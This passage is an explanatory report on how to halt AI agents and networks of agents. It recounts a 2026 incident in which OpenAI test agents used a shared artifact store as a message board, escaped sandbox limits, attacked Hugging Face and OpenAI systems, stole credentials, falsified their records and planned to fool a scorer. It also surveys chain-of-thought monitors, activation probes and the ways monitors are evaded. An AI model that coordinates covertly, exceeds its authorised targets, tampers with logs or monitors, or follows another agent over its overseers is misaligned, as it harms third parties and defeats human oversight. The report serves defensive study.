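# Halting dangerous AI reasoning and preventing its recurrence in networks of agents

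## What it means to halt an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop, choosing each action based on the result of the last. It can search the web, run programs, send messages and change records. To halt an agent is to suspend or end its activity, with anything from a short pause to a full shutdown. Developers and regulators want to be able to do this because an agent can do harm faster than a person can follow. Some of that harm may begin in dangerous cognition, meaning reasoning or internal processing that an authorised judge treats as likely to lead to serious harm. The need to halt agents became plain in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software.

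*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how institutions interrupt running systems, starts with a simpler machine, an escalator with a red stop button. Anyone can see the danger, anyone may press the button, and the whole machine stops. An AI agent has no such button. Its parts run on different computers, often under different owners, and it may have started other tasks before anyone objects.

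### The parts, and how to stop each one

A language model is stored as a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The developer keeps the weights in files, and anyone who has the files can copy them. Loading the weights onto processors creates a running copy of the model, which takes in text and produces text. Developers run many copies at once. Stopping one copy does not change or delete the weights, just as closing a program does not uninstall it.

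A running copy of a model produces only text. A program called the harness turns that text into action. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the loop it runs. The harness sends the model a request, runs any tools the answer calls for, includes the results in the next request, and repeats until the task is finished. The model's request to use a tool is a tool call. The model, harness and tools together make up the agent, which may start another agent, called a sub-agent, to do part of its work.

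As Perez points out, a model asked to send an email only writes a request, and the email is sent only if the program that holds the account executes it. That program is conventional software, so revoking its password, closing its account or cutting its connection will stop it, whatever the model writes. To do this, somebody has to know which accounts and connections the agent is using.

Suppose a company has told an agent to move 10,000 files from an old server to online storage. The agent copies each file, checks the copy and deletes the original. Halfway through, it has a sub-agent checking copies, has scheduled a job to wipe the old server at midnight, and has emailed new links to some clients. A monitor (a person, program or model that watches agents and raises alarms) then detects that the agent is about to copy the payroll into a folder open to the internet. An order to "stop the AI"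 could mean any of five things.

The narrowest way to halt an agent is to stop one action. For example, the harness rejects a tool call that would copy the payroll, and the agent carries on with the next file. It may also try to copy the payroll with a different tool.

Stopping the run ends this job, though the company could start the agent again tomorrow with the same instructions and memory. Even stopping a run is easy to get wrong. Joshi holds that once a harness accepts a stop, it should start no new tools and send the model no new requests. In tests of Joshi's own harness, a stop during a 30-second command immediately returned "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished in all three trials. Although three trials on one harness can't show how common the fault is, they do show that a message reporting a stop is poor evidence that the work has stopped.

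A wider halt stops the agent and all its sub-agents. *L3M* (2026), a design for a harness whose agents can extend themselves, has an operation for this called retiring. It removes the agent's authority along with its body, so nothing can run as that agent again. It also retires every descendant, starting with the deepest.

Withdrawing every copy of a model is a much blunter measure, because every agent that depends on the model loses it, however harmless the agent's task. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Perez, the company withdrew both models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality, and it finished restoring Fable 5 on July 1. A developer can withdraw every copy only while it controls the weights, since it cannot recall files that other people have downloaded.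 It can also halt only some uses of a model. In August 2026, OpenAI continued developing its model Astra but paused the internal uses that did not meet its strengthened security controls.

Last, a developer can stop further training. Perez records two cases at Anthropic in 2026. In February, the company rolled back the training of a model called Mythos Preview after finding reward hacking, and in April it froze some of its reinforcement learning environments.

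In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Reward hacking is scoring well without doing what the designers wanted. For example, a model rewarded for getting software to pass its tests may learn to alter the tests. Because this behavior is stored in the weights, every running copy has it, and halting one agent does not remove it. Interruptions during training can also shape behavior, which is why researchers are interested in safe interruptibility, the property that being interrupted does not teach a learning agent to avoid or seek interruption.

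Chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers. In the file example, the model might mention that the public folder is quicker to write to, and a monitor reading this could flag it before any tool call. But the written reasoning does not always match the processing that leads to the action, and Perez reports that researchers regard it as a fragile source of warning that may disappear.

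### Refusal, pause, isolation and rollback

A model's refusal to copy payroll records to a public folder is welcome, but it does not halt the agent. The harness keeps running, a job set for midnight is still scheduled, and a reworded request may get a different answer. Corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown and not interfere with them, matters a great deal, but a company that wants the agent stopped tonight needs controls that work without the agent's consent.

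A pause is the mildest real halt. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a design for controlling agents inside companies, defines a pause as suspending the agent at its current point until a stated condition holds, with its state saved so that it can continue. The definition allows a time limit, after which the agent resumes anyway. If nobody answered the alarm before that limit expired, the payroll could go public unless a later check caught it.

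Isolation cuts the agent off from storage, email and other agents, but may leave it running, sometimes deliberately. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes testers who let an agent continue inside a contained environment to see whether it looks for another way out or recruits a second agent. Isolating the file agent would protect the payroll but not the old server, because the midnight job no longer needs the agent.

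A rollback returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint and reverses what it has done since. The five-plane design marks the moment at which a tool call takes effect outside the system. Blocking the call is enough before that moment, but afterwards somebody has to compensate for its effects. The company can copy files back to the old server, but it cannot unsend the emails to its clients. *L3M* has the same limit, since its rewind restores files from a journal but cannot reverse anything that has already left the host machine. Rollback makes sense only after a halt, since an agent that is still moving files will undo the repair.

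Full shutdown ends the program, and doing so quickly is not always best. An abrupt shutdown could leave one file half copied and others with their originals deleted and their copies unchecked. The company needs a safe state, in which the stopped system does no further harm and leaves nothing half done that could cause harm. The EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems can halt in a safe state but, as Perez observes, does not define one. Standards for industrial machinery are more helpful because they distinguish cutting power immediately from making a controlled stop and then cutting power. Cutting power immediately is right if the payroll is seconds from publication, but the agent can be allowed to finish the copy if the only danger is a damaged file.

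### From detection to restart

Computer security already has a routine for incidents, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services, in a talk abstract that NIST (2026) published, calls this lifecycle proven but argues that every phase needs rethinking when the asset under attack is a model, a training pipeline or an autonomous agent. When the agent is the source of danger, it helps to split the work into seven steps. Two of them depend on terms that are central to later disputes. The trigger is the evidence sufficient to begin a stop, and stop authority is the right to order one.

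| Step | In the file example | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A monitor sees the plan to copy the payroll to a public folder | An alarm, with the evidence behind it |
| Decide | Someone with stop authority, or a rule set in advance, finds that the evidence meets the trigger | An order that names what to stop and how |
| Interrupt | The harness starts no new tool calls and the company revokes the agent's access | A list of what has stopped and what is unfinished |
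| Reach a safe state | Staff cancel the midnight job and deal with the half-copied file | A system that can wait without doing harm |
| Preserve evidence | Staff save the logs, the chain of thought, the agent's memory and its settings | A record from which to find the cause |
| Remediate | Staff correct the instructions and permissions that made the mistake possible | A changed system, with tests of the change |
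| Restart | Someone with authority lets the agent resume under closer watch | Fresh behaviour for the monitor to check |

Real incidents will not always follow this order. The decision to stop can come first, as conditions set in advance that apply automatically. Lu wants activity that could affect real systems or people to stop without waiting for several supervisors to agree. Some of the steps that make the system safe may also have to come before the interruption. Lu's example is a program that starts a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. Stopping the agent would start the task, so the operator has to disable the task first. If the agent runs a service that people depend on, a trusted replacement also has to take over before the agent stops.

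Preserving evidence is the easiest step to get wrong. Perez warns that cutting the power may corrupt the logs, and tidying up can also destroy them. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) automates detection, containment, recovery and prevention for agents. Under one of its example rules, when a copy of a sensitive file turns up in an unprotected directory, the agent deletes it, confirms that no other sensitive file is exposed, and ends its task. The system then uses the details of the incident to write a new rule that blocks similar plans. Across three kinds of agent, detection succeeded more than 90% of the time, and clean-up and prevention more than 95%.

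Those are good figures for honest mistakes. But in this system the agent itself judges whether an incident has occurred and carries out the clean-up, which is a weak safeguard if there is reason to distrust the agent. Lu instead uses an independent verifier, which the agent cannot alter, to check for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access after the shutdown.

Fixing the problem before restarting the agent seems to be the one ordering that is hard to give up. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) is about catastrophes far larger than a leaked payroll, but its reasoning also applies here: lifting containment before removing the threat returns everyone to the same danger as before. Lu asks for two checks before a restart, one of the configuration and one of any saved state that the agent will reuse. If the file agent's memory still records the public folder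 as the best destination, the restarted agent will use that folder again.

### What a network adds

A network of agents is a set of agents that can affect one another through messages, delegation or shared systems, whether or not anyone intended it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a deliberately designed network that writes a financial report. One agent has a second gather news and company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse the trends, then assembles the result. If someone halts only the first agent, the other three may keep working on a report that no agent will assemble.

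*Airlock* (2026), a proposal for containing harm among many agents, reviews the stop controls in common agent frameworks and finds that most are cooperative, meaning that work stops only if the component doing it responds to the request. Forcing a stop requires killing the process. Under A2A, a protocol agents use to exchange tasks, an operator can cancel only one task at a time, and the cancellation may fail. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received their messages keep working after a cancellation.

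Information an agent finds can remain available to other agents after it is shut down. Suppose the file agent had found an administrator's password and saved it in notes that the company's other agents read. Shutting it down would leave the password in the notes and with every agent that had already read them. Lu proposes that the shutdown cover saved instructions and shared memory as well as running programs, along with any work other agents have begun based on them. That requires good records of which agent started what. Where the records have gaps, the operator has to stop unrelated tasks too.

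*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that change themselves as they work, distinguishes between a blocked event, a repaired object and repaired descendants. In the company's case, these would be stopping the payroll copy, deleting the password from the notes, and dealing with every agent that had used it. Blocking the event is no evidence that the descendants have been repaired. Under the survey's standard, anyone claiming a recovery has to identify the affected descendants, test whether they are still influenced, and disclose what could not be inspected.

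Responsibility is divided too. The company that deployed the file agent can revoke its access to tools, but the model usually runs on servers that the model's provider controls, and the harness may run on a third firm's cloud. Perez finds that each of these parties can stop only part of the system. Tool calls already issued may still go through after the provider cuts off the model, and the model keeps serving other users after the company shuts down the harness. The online storage in the example may belong to yet another firm, whose staff don't know about the agent and would see only an unusual number of files arriving. Tomašev and colleagues use an older phrase, the "problem of many hands", for the related difficulty of tracing accountability when a result has many contributors.

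## A case from 2026: the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. Nobody had told them to attack a real company. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but the agents had found a way to leave one another messages, the first on May 12, and so had become a network. In late May, on June 27 and on July 5, OpenAI staff noticed part of what was going on, but the company did not begin stopping the agents until July 19.

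Two accounts of the incident came out on August 26. OpenAI's technical report covers the whole period, while METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concentrates on the week of July 7 to 13. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out that investigation with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

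### A note asking for a file

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, which are virtual computers that limit what an agent can reach. Many of the sandboxes had no internet access, but the agents still needed to install ordinary software, so OpenAI let them download it from a shared internal server running a product called Artifactory. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another therefore used the same server, many of them with the same password.

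On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't get. It reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have the file, so it left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the next day, other agents were finding such notes and began to write their own. They didn't have to hack anything, because the shared password let them write to the store. By May 26, some agents had also got around the block on internet access, partly with information from the message board.

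At about this time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the board and saw forbidden internet access. This justified pausing the training run or closing the store to messages, and either would have been less disruptive than what came later. OpenAI does not say what the team did with the information, only that it had not reached the leaders who ran the response in July. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for the public, OpenAI concedes that weak escalation of early warnings contributed to the incident. Its new rules will make unauthorised coordination between agents a reason to escalate, which suggests that in May the team had no agreed trigger for escalation.

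The delay mattered because OpenAI was still training several research models with reinforcement learning in May and June, including the one that later led the attack. When OpenAI reviewed one of that model's training runs, it found that the more serious unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply during the run.

### The alert of June 27

By late June, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking. On June 26, agents taking the test gained administrator control of the shared store.

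The next day a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. The responders traced it to ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the evaluation didn't need to be stopped.

This seems the least excusable of the missed chances, since detection had worked and the diagnosis was largely right. OpenAI has not published the staff's reasons. Signs of hacking may not have looked alarming in a hacking test, but each agent had an assigned target to attack, and the store was not that target. The responders also appear to have missed the administrator access, which OpenAI reports finding only on July 5, and so to have thought the intrusion less serious than it was. A rule that any activity outside the assigned target stops the run would have required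 a stop here, however far the agents had got.

Pressure to finish the tests may also have been a factor. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report about two employees who had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the newspaper, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time, and the company added no security protocols. The exchange gives some idea of how managers might have received a request to halt a test, though it isn't evidence about what happened on June 27.

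### The failed repair of early July

The agents kept control of the store for another week. Late on July 4 their activity overloaded it, and it went down. Monitoring raised an alert on July 5, and this time the responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had administrator control. They took the store offline, preserved its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. By early on July 6 they had rebuilt the store and got it running again, after removing the shared password and blocking the known route to administrator access. OpenAI also reported the flaw to the product's developer. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

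This was a quick and competent server repair, but an inadequate response to agents that had been organising for nearly eight weeks. The rebuild erased the message board, but OpenAI describes that as a side effect. The leaders of the response did not know that the board existed or why communication between the agents mattered, although one team had seen the board in May and the on-call responders had identified it eight days earlier.

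The repair also didn't change the model, which had trained for weeks while the message board and the forbidden internet access were both working. A hint of trouble came on July 6, when something tried and failed three times to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store. OpenAI could have run a small batch of agents before a full restart to see whether they looked for the old routes.

Instead it launched tens of thousands. The earliest runs that METR examined began at about 21:00 UTC on July 7. Agents reached the public internet at 00:06 on July 8, and by 16:01 they had a new message board in the rebuilt store.

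### Eleven days without an alarm

The most important board began later on July 8, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked the others for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. METR found that by July 13, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now a public product.

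A few agents acted as coordinators and handed out assignments. One of them, which called itself PHASEONE[big], sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early on July 11 the agents extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers, and that afternoon they began running their own commands there. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold on one server to administrator access across several groups of machines. In all, they ran code on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined in, though a few agents refused.

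Thirteen hours is long enough for a person to intervene, but in July nobody at OpenAI knew there was a reason to. The company used programs to monitor chains of thought in much of its other work, but not in these evaluations. The monitors would have had plenty to find. For example, one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." OpenAI now estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

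Two events slowed the attack. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. METR suspects some outside process killed them but does not know what it was. On July 13, Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out of its systems. It could do this without knowing who was running them, but the agents carried on.

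Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were responsible until a week after the breach (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On July 20, Hugging Face told OpenAI that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. If Hugging Face already had the server name on July 17, the two companies could have identified the attackers three days sooner.

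### From alert to stop on July 19

By then the agents had gone much further into OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI's log for July 19 shows how much they did after the alert.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual account activity |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine outside their container |
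| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account |
| 17:34 | Agents solve one of the hacking tasks OpenAI had given them |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 00:55, July 20 | Responders delete the new administrator account |

Five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first stop. The alert came at 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. June 27 and July 5 also fell on weekends, so thin staffing may explain part of the trouble. The delay was dangerous because the 956 secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, and agents that can interfere with a monitor may be able to prevent the next alert.

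The responders also seem to have lacked a quick way to stop everything at once. OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by task or type of agent. It expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes.

On July 20 the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, which linked the two investigations. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21 and was still shutting down related models on July 29.

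### What drove the agents

OpenAI names four patterns behind the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. The most telling figures are about persistence. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

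OpenAI also found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to use the board. This effect is hard to separate from that of impossible tasks, because an agent with a solvable task can finish early while one with an impossible task keeps using its allowance. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve as intended, which is more than the 22% that no model had passed. If both figures are right, models had passed at least 70 tasks by some unintended method before anyone became alarmed.

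Training had encouraged such methods. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got into where the original was stored, copied it and received a positive reward. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official tool, and believes they carried the habit to unofficial channels. On the board, a message from another agent could override an agent's doubts. One agent paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

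The evaluation also ran without the instructions and controls that OpenAI uses in its public products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding the usual ChatGPT instructions and harness could cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

OpenAI and METR emphasize different motives for the agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as looking for answers to steal. METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The main motive was understanding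 the scorer for about 60 and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30, but METR did not have time to check these labels carefully. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the main reason for the attack. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check the agents expected, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

### What the investigations left out

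The outside team spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the period to be examined, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records came from July 7 or later. The agreed questions did not cover how the behavior arose in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or how well it responded. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, and it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR states that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credit for OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that, when drafting the report and negotiating redactions, it weighed the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

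Some of the evidence is weak. The team had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for much of the analysis. METR caught several of Sol's errors, expects there are others, and cannot rule out deliberate deception. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, though the cases METR found were small tests. The team also could not question the research model that led the attack. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) credits OpenAI for inviting outsiders but objects that the company chose the investigators and decided what they saw.

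OpenAI's report covers more, and the security firm CrowdStrike helped to validate its key findings. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that it contains almost no verbatim reasoning from the models and none from employees. Forlini notes that it also leaves out the prompt that OpenAI gave the agents. METR partly fills that gap by reporting that the instructions allowed the agents to use only the specified flaw. The decision on June 27 to let the evaluation run remains unexplained. OpenAI reports it without giving a reason, and METR did not examine the decision, although the period it reviewed includes that date.

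Outsiders may find it harder to get answers in future. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the incident. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that one of them, Tomek Korbak, was METR's technical contact and attributes the dismissal to how he communicated with METR. OpenAI says that the three broke its rules on handling information, and has not linked the firings to METR or to the incident. In a joint letter, the three worry that the company may use the firings to justify giving outside auditors less access. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August. Because that inquiry does not depend on OpenAI's invitation, it may have a better chance of establishing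 why the evaluation kept running after June 27.

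## Detecting dangerous reasoning and behaviour

The alerts that reached OpenAI's responders in June and July came from tools that watch computers and networks. These tools record what an agent does but not why. A monitor can also read the agent's chain of thought, measure activity inside the model, or look for patterns across many agents. The chain of thought can give earlier warning than logs, at least when it reflects the agent's actual reasoning, and some dangers are visible only by comparing agents.

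### Actions and system logs

The simplest detectors compare events on a system with a list of suspicious patterns or with the system's normal activity. On June 27, OpenAI's tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries a series of network entry points to find which ones respond. Such evidence is hard to dispute because it shows what happened, regardless of what the agent wrote about it.

Detection also tends to come late. A rule for catching break-ins would have missed the first note on the message board, because the agent saved it with a valid password. By the time the port sweep set off the alert, agents already controlled the store. OpenAI is now adding tripwires, which are decoys such as a fake password that no assigned task requires. They should be especially useful in a hacking test, where much of the normal activity looks like an attack.

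A harness can hold a tool call for review before running it. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, has a mode in which a second model reviews any call that needs elevated permissions. When OpenAI tested this reviewer on records of the incident, it found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. But saving a note with a shared password might not have counted as needing elevated permissions, so the message board could still have started.

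Most live monitoring lags behind the agent's actions. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on its models, describes a system that reviews reasoning and actions while the agent keeps working. The system can stop a conversation, but the action that triggered the stop may already be complete. Coverage also depends on how the developer connects to the model. The system can block further work through some connections but can only send an alert through others, and it does not run at all on one of OpenAI's interfaces.

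Logs are useful only if the agent cannot change them. METR's AI classifiers missed some of the cases in which agents had falsified records of their own actions, although OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors read. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which agents had weakened their own monitoring because they took routine coding instructions as permission. A monitor therefore has to be out of the agent's reach. It should run on a separate machine, under an account whose password the agent cannot read, and an alarm should go off if it suddenly stops reporting. Telling agents to leave the monitor alone is not enough, because they can misread that instruction too.

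### Written reasoning

A chain-of-thought monitor is usually another language model. It receives the agent's task, reasoning and tool calls, plus a description of the behaviour to look for, and judges whether that behaviour is present and how serious it is. Its advantage is that it can detect a dangerous plan before the agent acts on it.

In July, the agents' reasoning contained many plans for a monitor to catch. METR found that agents trying to fool the scorer often said so explicitly in their reasoning. They worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but showed little interest in disguising their thoughts. METR suspects this is related to OpenAI's policy of trying not to train on chains of thought, which may have left the agents unconcerned about a scorer reading them.

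Even when agents reason this openly, the number flagged depends on the criteria used. METR's classifier found a clear interest in tampering with transcripts in at least 20% of the agents, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%.

The larger doubt is whether the text reflects what drives the model. Researchers test this by putting a misleading hint in the prompt and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews several of these tests. In one, researchers reordered the answer options to favour a particular choice. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked it, and their explanations never mentioned the order. Those models are old, but *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that models trained to reason by reinforcement learning disclosed relying on a hint less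 than 20% of the time.

How well a monitor works depends on which text it receives. Many models now produce long private thinking followed by a short answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had led one of 12 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) to a wrong answer. The thinking and the visible answer diverged in 55.4% of them. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, so a result for one model is a poor guide to another. Other research cited in *Lie to Me* (2026) also suggests that the private thinking may be more faithful than the answer. A company that receives only the answer, or a summary of the thinking, can't monitor the model as well as its developer can.

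Even a model's full thinking can mislead a reader. Models sometimes write down a mistake and then correct it without saying so. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes a finding by Boppana and colleagues that models can also go on writing long after they have settled on an answer.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) separates faithfulness, which is whether the reasoning explains how the model reached its answer, from monitorability, which is whether a monitor can detect a particular behaviour from that reasoning. Reasoning that isn't faithful can still reveal the behaviour a monitor is looking for.

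*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) scores monitorability with a method that also starts by changing the prompt. For example, if a model gets 40 of 100 questions right on its own and 80 right with a hint in the prompt, about 40 of the 80 successes are due to the hint. A monitor reading the reasoning should therefore attribute at least half of the successes to the hint. The score compares that minimum with the share the monitor actually attributes to it.

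Chain-of-thought monitoring is most likely to work on tasks too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tests this by inserting errors into the reasoning and checking whether the model's continuation follows them. It concludes that a task's difficulty affects how much the model relies on the written reasoning. This is encouraging, because breaking into a well-defended company is difficult. But *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that monitoring isn't guaranteed to work even when the model needs to write out its reasoning. An agent might need to write out every step of a plan but not the plan's purpose.

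*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, October 2025) used a language model to rate whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether the reasoning contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models received high ratings on hard benchmarks. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, cautioned that they had measured how models reason by default, and that this does not replace testing models that are trying to evade a monitor.

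GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, shows why they were right to be cautious. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra is also better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, and it can sometimes evade monitors under adversarial conditions, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. The flag count alone therefore can't show whether Astra misbehaves less or more of its misbehaviour goes undetected, though OpenAI has other evidence that it is better aligned.

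Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if the model covertly sandbagged (deliberately underperformed), "we would likely be unable to catch it". The company treats chain-of-thought monitoring as an extra layer of protection behind the model's alignment. It also tries not to grade chains of thought in training, because it expects that enough pressure on them would make them harder to monitor.

### A test made with hindsight

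OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the breach if they had been running on the hacking evaluations. That estimate is believable, given how openly the agents reasoned, but it is much weaker evidence than a live alarm would have been.

OpenAI used lessons from the investigation to make its monitors better at detecting the kinds of behaviour involved in the incident for its wider review of past runs. If the system in the estimate was improved in the same way, it was searching for something its designers already knew was there. A live monitor has to detect dangers that nobody has described in advance, and the next incident may not involve a message board.

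The estimate also doesn't include how many harmless runs the same system would have flagged that week. Staff may well dismiss a real alert if it is one of a hundred. And an alert doesn't stop anything by itself, as the one on June 27 showed.

"More than a day" is also vague. In OpenAI's timeline, agents took over an application on Modal, a cloud computing service, about 44 hours before confidential data was first taken from Hugging Face's servers. Paging someone 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach would have been early enough for Hugging Face but too late for the Modal customer who owned the application.

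The test does show that monitoring failed because of gaps in coverage, before its ability to detect problems came into play. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models of Astra's class, the rule covers every use in which the model has tools. If a similar rule had been in force in May, it would also have applied to the training runs in which the agents first learned to leave one another notes, provided the models were capable enough.

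### Inside the model

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that looks for a pattern in them. To build one, researchers collect examples with and without the behaviour they want to detect, record the activations, and fit a set of weights that separates the two groups. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation by its weight, then adds up the results and a constant. This gives a score, *s* = *w* · *h* + *b*, where *w* is the list of weights, *h* the list of activations and *b* the constant. If the score passes a threshold, the probe raises an alarm.

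Probes take little compute because they use activations the model has to compute anyway, whereas a chain-of-thought monitor runs a second model over the whole transcript. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites research in which probes detected deceptive intent and high-stakes interactions, often earlier and more efficiently than text classifiers. However, a probe for high stakes, like the kind in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), might well respond to a medical emergency as strongly as to an attack, so its alarm is best used to decide which conversations deserve a check that takes more compute.

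Dangerous behaviour is rare, so developers have few real examples for building a probe. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) argues that a few are enough. If that holds for agents on long tasks, a developer could build a probe soon after a first incident.

A probe can also raise an alarm before the model has written anything, and the harness can then block the answer or stop generation partway through. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) identifies this early warning as the one thing that only probes can offer. The study was about hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as fact. In all but the smallest models, the model's confidence in its own output detected hallucinations at least as well as the probe did. Adjusting the activations to correct the errors failed in all seven models tested. These findings may not apply to dangerous reasoning,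 but if they do, the harness can use a probe to decide when to stop a model, but not to correct it.

Using a probe requires access to the model's internals, which a company renting an agent from a provider doesn't have. It is also hard to know what a probe has learned to recognise. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) examines this with groups of agents that discuss a decision in public for four rounds while some of them secretly collude. The monitor gets the public messages and each agent's activations, but not the private channel or the secret instructions.

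The test includes innocent agents that a probe might mistake for colluders. Some receive the instructions to collude and refuse, and others use a private channel honestly. A probe that had only learned to recognise the instructions would flag the agents that refused. Until the collusion begins, a colluder receives exactly the same input as an honest agent, so an alarm before that point can't be a response to the collusion.

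### Patterns across agents

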